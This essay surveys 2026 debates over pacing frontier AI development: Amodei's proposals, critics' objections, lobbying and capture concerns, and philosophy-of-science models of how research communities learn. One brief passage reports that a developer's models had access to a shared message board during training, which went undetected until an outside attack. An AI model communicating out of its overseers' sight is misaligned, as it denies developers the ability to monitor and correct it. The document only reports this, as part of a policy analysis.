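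Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, opened *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by asking what concrete steps pacing requires. He supports much of the proposal but complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. Some of the principles are more concrete than others. Congress could put incident reports and access for evaluators into a bill almost as they stand. To moderate the rate of progress, it would have to define a unit of capability, choose somebody to measure it and decide how much progress per year is acceptable, and developers would fight over all three. The 14-day wait is a definite rule, but Amodei calls it an experiment, and two weeks may be too short to find a subtle flaw.

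Coordination among democracies also leaves out most of the world. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, an article from the Toda Peace Institute, accepts that the risk is as large as Amodei says but concludes that his coalition is too small to address it. It calls for a United Nations verification process in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would be central to setting testing and reporting standards. This follows from Amodei's own reasoning, since if a pandemic would kill people in countries with no AI industry, those countries have a claim to a say in the rules.

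Amodei's two aims for China are in tension. He wants to cooperate with China on safety, and in the November essay he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He also wants to keep China from getting advanced chips, remote access to data centres and stolen model weights, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the slowdown is safe for America only because the export controls work.

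### What OpenAI and Hassabis want

Hassabis made his proposal two weeks before the employees published their statement. On 14 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is private, but which most American stockbrokers must join and a federal agency oversees.

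Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that design choices would determine whether such a body could work. The most important choice is probably whether membership is mandatory. If it is voluntary, the body will mostly supervise companies that were already willing to be careful.

OpenAI called for binding rules on 9 September. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

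Lehane asked for regulation based on capability, in which a developer's duties depend on what its model can do. Anthropic's June proposal instead used a threshold of computing power, which is easier to measure and lets a company know in advance whether the rule will apply. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with little computing power, the threshold would miss models that a capability test would catch. Under either rule, a developer who thinks AI is harmless faces the same requirement as one who fears it.

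### What a standard does that debate cannot

These proposals differ over who should do the checking, but they rest on much the same argument. Most of the people whom a cyberattack or an engineered virus would harm have no say in how developers test their models. Some of that harm would be permanent, so nobody can wait to see whose view was right. And if one company decides a model is too dangerous to release, another can still release a similar one. When many developers can act separately, the most optimistic may decide for everyone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

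Debate can improve a company's stated policy, but outsiders can't tell from reading it whether anyone follows it. A developer might promise to test every model for biological risks, then skip the tests when a rival announces a launch. Evaluators who work inside the company have a good chance of noticing. Amodei therefore treats them as the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and he cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

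Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. This objection is strong against embedded evaluators as a voluntary scheme, since METR cannot fine Anthropic, but weaker against Amodei's full proposal, which would let the government block a model. Even without penalties, evaluators who are free to publish could embarrass a company that broke its word. But this works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and those are probably not the ones that most need watching.

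A standard also applies to developers who haven't been persuaded. Suppose ten companies have models of similar power, and nine protect the weights well because they accept the arguments for doing so. A thief will then target the tenth. Another year of discussion might persuade that company, but a security requirement would bind it from the day the law took effect. The other nine could still do more than the law requires. However, if lawmakers choose the wrong requirement, it will apply to all ten companies.

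Even when developers agree, they also need assurance about what the others will do. Two developers might each want three more months of testing, and be willing to take them if the other did, but fear losing customers by waiting alone. Neither would wait, even though they had the same values and the same beliefs about the danger, so debate would not help. A binding rule solves this problem by assuring each developer that the other will wait too. Leo Gao described the industry this way in his comment on the July statement, writing that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

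Assurance isn't enough if one developer would rather keep going while the other waits. That developer will sign the agreement and break it unless the penalty for cheating exceeds the profit. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of developer a company is. On the day of the September essay, Altman publicly agreed with Amodei in a reply that Manton Reece quoted on his blog, and wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Perhaps OpenAI really was waiting for another developer to join it in slowing down. But a company gives up nothing by agreeing until somebody has to slow down, so a sensible standard would plan for cheating.

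Tying the slowdown to a test result can make agreement easier. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and that developers pause together each time a model fails. Developers would not have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI will be. Someone who expects every model to pass should see almost no burden in promising to pause. Developers would still have to agree on the test, however, and a sceptic may fear that a cautious evaluator will set it so that models fail.

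### Whether customers and courts are enough

Zuckerberg and Huang think companies already have good reasons to be careful. Zuckerberg wrote in September that people won't want agents that are misaligned with them, so laboratories have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports this and Huang's remarks on the same day at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He said a company should pause and fix a product it notices isn't safe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

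They are right about a large class of faults. An agent that deletes its user's files or buys the wrong plane ticket will lose customers, and its developer will fix it without action from Congress. But customers mostly reward a model for serving them. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers will be happy with a model that does what he asks, and the hospital may not be one of the developer's customers. Huang's advice also depends on the company noticing the problem. Under commercial pressure it may not look hard, and some dangers will show up only in tests that nobody has required it to run.

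Legal liability does better here, because people who never bought the product can still sue. That makes it the stronger half of Zuckerberg's argument. But courts award compensation after the harm, and victims have to show which model caused it and that the developer was careless. A big enough disaster could also cost more than the developer owns. Because a company can't lose more than it has, it may treat a loss ten times that size as no worse than one that bankrupts it.

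Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, adding that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. Regulation and liability can also strengthen each other. Courts have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that is only a few years old, and a common standard would give them a starting point.

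At the Salesforce conference, Amodei also argued against leaving safety to competition. When a company has an accident, its rivals are tempted to attack it as unsafe, but he thinks they should examine their own records. He added that slowing down would sacrifice less than people suppose, because companies are using maybe only 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. That figure is clearly a rough guess, but even if the true share were 50%, customers could still gain a lot from existing models while developers worked on safer ones. The delay would still harm patients waiting for a cure that only a stronger model could find.

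### Why Amodei needs companies to differ

Amodei's own strategy, which he calls the "race to the top", relies on competition between companies with different practices. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and attracts talented people because of it, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. In the November essay, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

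This would be impossible if all companies behaved alike, because no practice would distinguish one employer from another. So Amodei's argument depends on some variety among developers and on the market forces that Zuckerberg and Huang praise. He disagrees with them about whether those forces are sufficient. Recruits and customers can push a company to adopt better practices if it wants to please them, but they have little influence over one that can hire and sell without a reputation for safety.

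Common standards need not end the race if they set a minimum. Embedded evaluators, for example, began as Anthropic's voluntary commitment. By the end of November, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry, and Amodei was asking Congress to make them compulsory. Anthropic was able to try the idea because no rule required every company to do something else, but without a law, any company could drop it next year.

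Mowshowitz thinks the standard Anthropic sets in the race to the top is still woefully inadequate, so copying it does not make the industry safe. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. Amodei himself concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A company that builds ever stronger models to gain influence over safety may create some of the danger it wants to prevent. A legal minimum would at least make other companies' safety depend less on Anthropic staying ahead.

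### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics distrust the proposals because of who is making them. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, warned that large AI companies could use safety as a pretext for rules that favour them. The South Korean news outlet iNews24 reported his warning alongside Financial Times figures on lobbying. OpenAI spent $2.22 million lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times as much. The newspaper judged that both companies wanted to prevent excessive regulation and gain influence over the rules.

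In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) made the charge more bluntly, writing that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". He noted that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all agreed with Amodei within hours. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the plan serves Anthropic alone. But they all run or own companies already at the frontier, so they would also be expected to agree if the rules protected established companies from newcomers. Musk is a partial exception, because iNews24 reports that he is wary of letting the big developers lead rulemaking through a joint oversight body.

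Opponents of common standards have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when companies build faster, and Meta, one of its major customers, worries that pre-release rules would favour large companies with closed models. Almost everyone in the industry has a stake in this debate, so self-interest alone cannot discredit an argument. A more useful test is how each rule would affect a small competitor.

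A duty to report accidents costs little. Mandatory testing costs more, and a company with ten billion dollars in revenue can absorb that cost more easily than one with ten million. A threshold like the one in Anthropic's June proposal spares small developers, but it burdens a challenger just as it begins to catch up. A power to reverse releases is harder on developers of open models, because they cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. These are good reasons to fund testing with public money or a levy on large companies, and to keep developers from choosing their own evaluators, but they are not evidence that an untested model is safe.

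Some of what Amodei asks for is hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company that wanted to use regulation to protect itself would ask for a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both provisions. He wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

OpenAI's position is less clear, because its president has donated to the campaign against state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that the company's strategist called the state-by-state route "reverse federalism". Companies can sincerely want binding rules and still care a great deal about which legislature writes them.

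The same suspicion arises with antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to develop models more slowly, the agreement could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is a stronger objection to private deals than to legislation. If Congress set the pace, the companies would not need to agree on it among themselves, and the public could see what the limit was and who had asked for it.

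Congress would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that build the models. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it is important to have AI expertise that AI companies do not own. Without it, a regulator will have to borrow experts from the companies it supervises, and will probably come to see the risks much as those companies do.

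## The objection that developers' views are the wrong range to protect

Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about whether the AI industry should slow down, but both run AI companies, as do many of the others whose opinions have shaped the dispute. A third group of critics objects to giving these opinions so much weight. They argue that policy is based on the wrong people's views whether it preserves developers' disagreements or turns their agreements into law, because everyone else has to live with the result.

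### Karpf's case against Amodei

Five days after Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) answered the question in his title, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, with "Not Dario Amodei". Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, concedes more than most critics do. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks of AI worse. But he thinks commercial ambition distorts good intentions in predictable ways, so he expects Anthropic to revise any proposal that hinders it. He would rather the state used its existing powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has said that the commission could enforce the rules against AI companies much more aggressively.

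Karpf's most detailed objection is about how embedded evaluators would be paid. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and its competitors offer top engineers eight or nine figures. If evaluators earn similar sums, he thinks the money will come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, he thinks they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books until the energy company's fraud came to light.

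The problem of pay is real, and a law requiring evaluators wouldn't remove it, since a government inspector can also hope for a job at Anthropic. But Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Karpf's better point is that even a sincere request for regulation gives the person making it too much influence over the details.

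A critic can hold this view without thinking AI is especially dangerous. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport blames the eccentric way a small group of companies pursues AI, and thinks innovation could continue safely enough if somebody fixed that.

### What "open" and "safe" leave out

The open-weights letter and *Pacing the Frontier* came out four days apart in July. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that they fit together, although they seem to ask for opposite things. Open models would make AI easier to embed throughout the economy and public life, while government-backed pacing could make a few frontier companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. Neither letter offers much to a teacher or a nurse who wants less AI at work.

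This is not because the companies all want the same thing. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five developers and found wide differences over who could stop a release:

- Anthropic wants a new agency that can block a model.
- Google wants developers to certify their own models to a body that industry would fund and government would supervise.
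- Microsoft's 2023 blueprint would have a regulator license both models and the data centres that train them.
- OpenAI would build up the government's existing testing centre, but does not address whether it could halt a release.
- Meta rejects review before release.

All five assume that private companies will build frontier AI and that the open question is how to supervise them. Battelle (2026), in *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, rejects that assumption. He thinks the executives' manifestos are really about who will own the customer, and suggests treating AI as a public good. He compares it to water and roads, but also to a car that a person owns outright, and these comparisons lead to different policies. A city can run a water system, but privately owned AI systems would depend on millions of owners being careful.

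Corporate power and accidents are also separate problems. A publicly owned laboratory could lose control of a model just as a private one could, so critics of corporate power still need a view on common safety standards, even if they want someone other than the companies to write them.

### Nadella's demand for wider representation

Nadella makes part of this argument from inside the industry. In a 14 June essay, covered in IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*, he warned against a world in which companies in every sector give up value to "a few models that eat everything they see". In September he applied the same argument to pacing, demanding a role for other countries and academia.

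He was objecting to a particular arrangement. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting since July to plan an industry standards body, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, citing The Information. Altman told OpenAI's employees that the laboratories had to push for such a body themselves and could not rely on support from the US government. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, compared the big developers to a cartel. By the end of September, the project had a name, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

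Microsoft would profit from the world that Nadella describes. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella criticises the concentration of AI power*, the company sells Copilot Cowork, which lets customers choose among model providers. Such a product is worth more when no single provider dominates. This financial interest explains why he makes the argument but doesn't refute it. A better check is whether he accepts the same principle for Microsoft. The company did open the code of conduct for its own models to public comment, which is a modest step, since Microsoft still decides which comments to adopt.

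### How money can mislead honest researchers

Interests can distort a range of views even when everyone is honest. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner used two computer models of a research community to show how this can happen. In both models, researchers test whichever of two treatments they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

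In Holman and Bruner's *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), one participant never stops producing results that favour the worse treatment. That is enough to prevent the honest researchers from ever converging on the truth. One remedy Holman and Bruner explore is to let researchers choose whom to trust.

Holman and Bruner's second model, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), doesn't require a biased researcher. The paper starts with a medical disaster. In the 1970s, cardiologists hoped that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs might endanger patients' lives, and his group tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks.

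Drug companies funded the quicker method. Morganroth had held his views before the companies approached him, so he did not change them for money. But the funding helped him publish more, and he gained influence over textbooks and government advisory panels. When Winkle found potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. The quick method became the default even for researchers without industry money. By the time a large randomized trial showed that the drugs increased deaths, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

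The model has 20 researchers. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, but each researcher's method makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. In one set of runs, the company funds anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48%. Funded researchers run more trials, so their colleagues see more of their data. They also train more newcomers, because newcomers are more likely to inherit the methods of productive researchers. The more the company spends, the less likely the community is to discover that patients are better off without the drug.

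The company can do this only if methods vary, because otherwise no researcher's methods would favor it more than another's. Variety made the community less reliable even without a company. This counts against the view that a range of approaches is always an advantage, but "variety" here means a spread of errors around the true value, so more of it brings more badly mistaken methods. Several sound methods that each caught what the others missed would be more useful.

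Public funding can make matters worse. When an agency in the model rewarded the most productive researchers, it mostly rewarded those whom the company had already made productive. The agency did better when it ignored industry-funded work, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real agency could identify all such work. They also made the company's task harder by having it learn from results which researchers to fund. The company could still overturn the consensus, and more diversity in the community made this easier. Funding researchers at random counteracted this, which is a further reason to consider the lottery that Krakovna suggested for AI safety grants.

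AI developers could have the same effect on safety research without meaning to. Suppose a company hires people who use a cheap test that its own models usually pass. If these testers publish a lot and train the next generation, their test may become the field's standard, even though none of them has been dishonest. There might then be few people left who know how to run a slower test that catches rarer dangers.

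### Manufactured doubt and false balance

The cigarette companies went further and tried to make a settled question look open. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) summarizes the history from Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). After a 1953 study linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the heads of six tobacco companies agreed to counter the research with other research. They set up a research committee, which sent a pamphlet emphasizing favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers in 1954. The industry did this even though its own research had linked smoking to health risks.

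Part of the strategy was to publicize independent studies that happened to help. Weatherall and colleagues tested this by adding policy makers and a propagandist to a model like Holman and Bruner's. The propagandist passes on only the real results that support the false conclusion. In many runs, the policy makers became nearly certain of that conclusion even though the scientists settled on the truth.

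Small studies make it easy for a propagandist to collect misleading results. If a treatment works 55% of the time, it will fail more often than it succeeds in about a quarter of trials with ten patients. With a thousand patients, this happens in fewer than one trial in a thousand.

Policy makers who listened to more of the scientists were harder to fool. But if the number they listened to stayed the same, adding scientists to the field often made them easier to fool, because the propagandist had more stray results to choose from. A wide range of views therefore does little to protect a senator who hears from only a few people, and it may help a lobbyist.

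Journalists can slow learning without meaning to deceive anyone. In another version of the model, a reporter passes on one result for each side in every round, much as American broadcasters had to give roughly equal time to opposing views between 1949 and 1987. The policy makers still move towards the truth, but never faster than if the reporter picked two results at random, and often much more slowly.

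Coverage of climate change was similar. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined articles published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although scientists generally agreed that humans were contributing. According to ScienceBlog's summary, 78% of articles were balanced on what to do about warming, and by 1989 and 1990 the newspapers were citing government officials more often than scientists.

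Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers misrepresented the science but objects to treating the policy figure as the same kind of failure. Scientists can establish that people are warming the planet, but whether to respond with a tax or a ban is a political choice, and reporters should cover both sides of it. Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* also reports that the imbalance had faded by 2005 and 2006, when the same newspapers were roughly in line with the scientific consensus.

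Inkstain's distinction is useful for AI. A test can show whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, so an article that gives equal space to an executive who denies the result misleads its readers. Whether Congress should slow the industry down is partly a question of values, so it is fair to give space to several answers. But a reporter who quotes only Amodei and Zuckerberg makes opinion look evenly split and leaves out most of the people the question concerns.

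The comparison with tobacco is limited because cigarette makers denied a danger that their own research had found, whereas several AI developers loudly warn of dangers in their own products. Some critics think the warnings also serve the companies' interests. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators said that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and the power to set their own safety rules.

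### What AI companies and executives spent in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $5.75 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to figures relayed by iNews24. The Brockmans' $25 million in election money for the campaign against state AI laws was more than four times as much. On the other side, Amodei gave $1 million to a political action committee that pushes for AI regulation, Nolan (2026) reported in July in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*.

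These gifts show how much a few people in the industry can amplify their own opinions. They don't measure each side's total strength, because the committees that spent $72.3 million before the elections had other donors too.

Other kinds of influence can't be reported as a figure. In August, Zuckerberg told President Trump by phone that he was worried about a national AI regulator, according to a Politico report that Wallstreetcn cites. A draft executive order to create a body like FINRA stalled at the end of the summer because too few people in the administration supported it. The call may have had nothing to do with that, but very few of the people an AI accident would harm have that kind of access to the president.

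### What excluding developers would lose

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordinating on safety would mean telling third parties how capable the companies' models are, which implies that outsiders don't fully know this now. A panel of professors that refused to hear from developers would have to rely partly on guesses when judging the models.

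Insiders can also be ignorant. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board through months of training, and that the company detected this only after the attack on Hugging Face. This is a good reason for outsiders to inspect the company's records, but they would need its engineers to explain the findings.

An interested party can also be right. The tobacco industry's research council supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues explain that cigarette makers liked his work because it pointed to another cause of the disease, but dismissing the finding because of their support would have been a mistake. Industry-funded cardiologists also played leading roles in the trial that showed the heart drugs were dangerous.

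Looking for sloppy work doesn't solve the problem either. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews of medical research in which industry-sponsored studies were more likely to favour the sponsor, yet their methods were at least as good as those of independent studies. A regulator who checks only the quality of each AI safety test a company submits could miss the same bias. The regulator also needs to see the tests the company chose not to publish, and to ask which tests nobody paid for.

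The charge of bias is also too easy to make. People tend to notice the interests of those they disagree with, but academics who want grants and campaigners who want donations have interests too. If having an interest disqualified a speaker, hardly anyone could take part in the debate.

Karpf and the other critics have a stronger argument about who should decide. Amodei probably knows far more than a nurse in Ohio about how a model might escape from a test, but he has no special knowledge of how much risk she should have to accept in return for faster cures. Congress can make him disclose what he knows about the model without letting him decide that for her.

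## When disagreement helps a group find the truth

Congress can write good rules for AI more easily if the people studying it are likely to find out which of their views is right. Philosophers of science and economists have built mathematical models of when a group learns more by pursuing several views or methods at once. In several of these models, variety helps only under certain conditions, and the AI industry meets only some of them.

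### Dividing researchers between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemistry in 1787, when the phlogiston theory was losing ground to Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose that one morning the evidence made phlogiston 51% likely and the new chemistry 49%, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist always worked on the likelier theory, they would all work on phlogiston until they heard the result, and then all switch to the new chemistry. Each chemist would be acting reasonably, but Kitcher thought that with the evidence so close, it would be better for the field if some chemists worked on each theory.

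Kitcher's real-world example was continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit's own choice was irrational given the evidence at the time.

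One of Kitcher's formulas shows how much a group can gain by dividing its work. Ten researchers want to solve a problem, and each can use method A or method B. If n of them use A, it works with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). If n of them use B, it works with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). No number of researchers can raise A's chance above 0.6 or B's above 0.3, and each extra person closes half of the remaining gap. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that both fail:

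| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance A works | Chance B works | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.150 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.595 | 0.263 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.591 | 0.281 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.581 | 0.291 | 0.70 |

The tenth researcher on method A raises its chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points. If she moves to method B, which is neglected, she gives it a 15% chance of working. The group should therefore put four people on B, even though everyone considers it half as promising as A.

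The gain depends on how the methods are related. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that at most one of them could succeed, so their chances add up and the six–four split succeeds 87% of the time. But if B worked only when A also worked, the same split would succeed 59% of the time, slightly less often than putting everybody on A.

On Kitcher's assumption, the best number of researchers for A is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k, where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings of the two methods, and k measures how quickly extra people raise a method's chances. In the example k is ln 2, so the formula gives 5.5, and five and six are equally good. Dividing the work is worthwhile when the group is large, each person adds a lot, or the ceilings are close. In a group of ten, B would have to be hundreds of times less promising than A before it was best to assign nobody to B.

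The result changes if a method achieves almost nothing until many people work on it. Kitcher tried a second formula with this property and found that everyone should work on the better method when the group is too small to exhaust even that one. Spreading a young field's few researchers across many approaches could therefore do harm.

Kitcher's researchers also agree completely about each method's chances of success and differ only in which one they work on. A grantmaker could produce the best split among ten people with identical opinions by paying four of them to use B. So this argument supports a variety of research, but it gives no reason to protect a range of opinions unless people will work hard only on methods they believe in.

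### What ambition can do

Nobody assigns researchers to methods across the whole AI industry, and Kitcher's researchers would choose badly if left to themselves. One person working alone has a 30% chance of success with method A and a 15% chance with method B. If each of the ten only wants to use the method more likely to work, they will all choose A.

Kitcher's solution relies on researchers' vanity. Suppose that researchers want to win a prize, and that when a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. Each researcher's chance is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With all ten on A, each has about a 6% chance, and the first to switch to B would have 15%. If each method has its own prize, in case both work, the group settles at seven on A and three on B. The group then succeeds 70% of the time, almost as often as under the best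 possible plan, although nobody was trying to help the group.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if others were close behind. He argued that this custom allocates effort efficiently when later successes bring society little extra benefit. Safety research meets this condition if developers publish their results. Once one company has told the others how to detect deception in a model, nobody gains much from a second company discovering the same technique. If the first company keeps the technique secret, the second discovery is as valuable as the first, because the other companies' models are still unsafe.

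Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes the first result is sound. Scientists often fail to reproduce published findings, and rewarding only the first discoverer discourages others from checking. This would be a serious weakness in AI safety, where several developers might adopt a test based on one company's report. Somebody would have to pay for repeat experiments, since competition for credit won't motivate researchers to run them.

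Ambition also fails to draw scientists to a neglected method that needs many people at once, because one person who switches alone accomplishes nothing and so has no reason to switch. Kitcher thought that laboratory directors could solve this by moving whole teams. Frontier developers are well placed to do the same, as Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety work suggest. But a company competes mainly for customers and investors, so it may not be rewarded for exploring a neglected safety method the way a scientist hopes to be rewarded for a discovery.

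### When sharing results leads everyone astray

Kitcher's model relies on a prize to draw researchers away from the method they think best. Zollman (2007) showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a group can keep pursuing different methods while everyone follows the evidence, if its members see less of one another's results.

He began with four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who think the new treatment is probably better try it. The other two stay with the old one, which doctors already know well, so they learn nothing about the new one by using it. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both trials go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse.

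When the four share their results and update by the rules of probability, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All of them now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such unlucky trials is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

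Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal that Holman and Bruner later adapted. Researchers start with random opinions and learn from their own results and those of the people they are connected to. In one arrangement they form a circle and each is connected only to their two neighbours, while in another everyone sees everyone's results.

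Over 10,000 runs of each arrangement, the circle reached the truth more often but more slowly. Zollman also compared every possible network of up to six people. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. Misleading chance results in one part of such a network spread slowly, and in the meantime somebody is still testing the better treatment.

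The effect occurs only when people can't learn about an option without trying it. If evidence about the abandoned treatment kept arriving from outside the group, the group would eventually correct itself. In AI research, trying a method is sometimes the only way to learn about it. If every developer dropped a training method after two disappointing experiments, nobody would produce the results that might show those experiments were unlucky.

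### How narrow the conditions are

In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran Zollman's model with many different settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that his result holds only in a small range of cases. This weakens the argument a company could make from Zollman for keeping its safety research to itself.

In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. A doctor would need to treat about 250,000 patients before the typical error from chance shrank to the size of that difference. Rosenstock and colleagues simulated ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients a round. They found that the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

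Larger groups also gained little from communicating less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the truth in 99.12% of runs and the circle in 100%. But the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

So limited communication helps when the options are almost equally good, there are few researchers and each collects little data. But in a different model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, where researchers often try the option they think is worse, more communication gives better results. More communication also helps when one participant is biased, as in Holman and Bruner's work on industry influence.

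Parts of AI safety resemble the difficult cases, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and disasters are too rare to provide much data. But Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone knows which real communities these simplified models describe. They also point out that it would be odd to restrict the flow of data where data is scarce. A group can let everyone see all the results and still protect itself from bad luck, either by demanding more evidence before it drops a theory or by having a few people keep exploring the less popular one.

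### Variety that ends

Variety helps in Zollman's model because it delays agreement until the group has enough evidence. He called this transient diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (2019) describes transient diversity as a period in which a community explores rival theories in parallel long enough to identify the best one, and then converges on it.

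The history of stomach ulcers shows how a period of disagreement can be too short. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, recall that doctors long disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria living in the stomach, and research on the bacterial theory nearly stopped. But the study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. A few people kept the theory alive, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the evidence that eventually vindicated it. Doctors could have cured ulcers with antibiotics decades earlier.

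But few people would want doctors to still be arguing about this. The dissenters were useful because they produced evidence that the rest of the profession eventually accepted. According to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, whatever keeps a community varied can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

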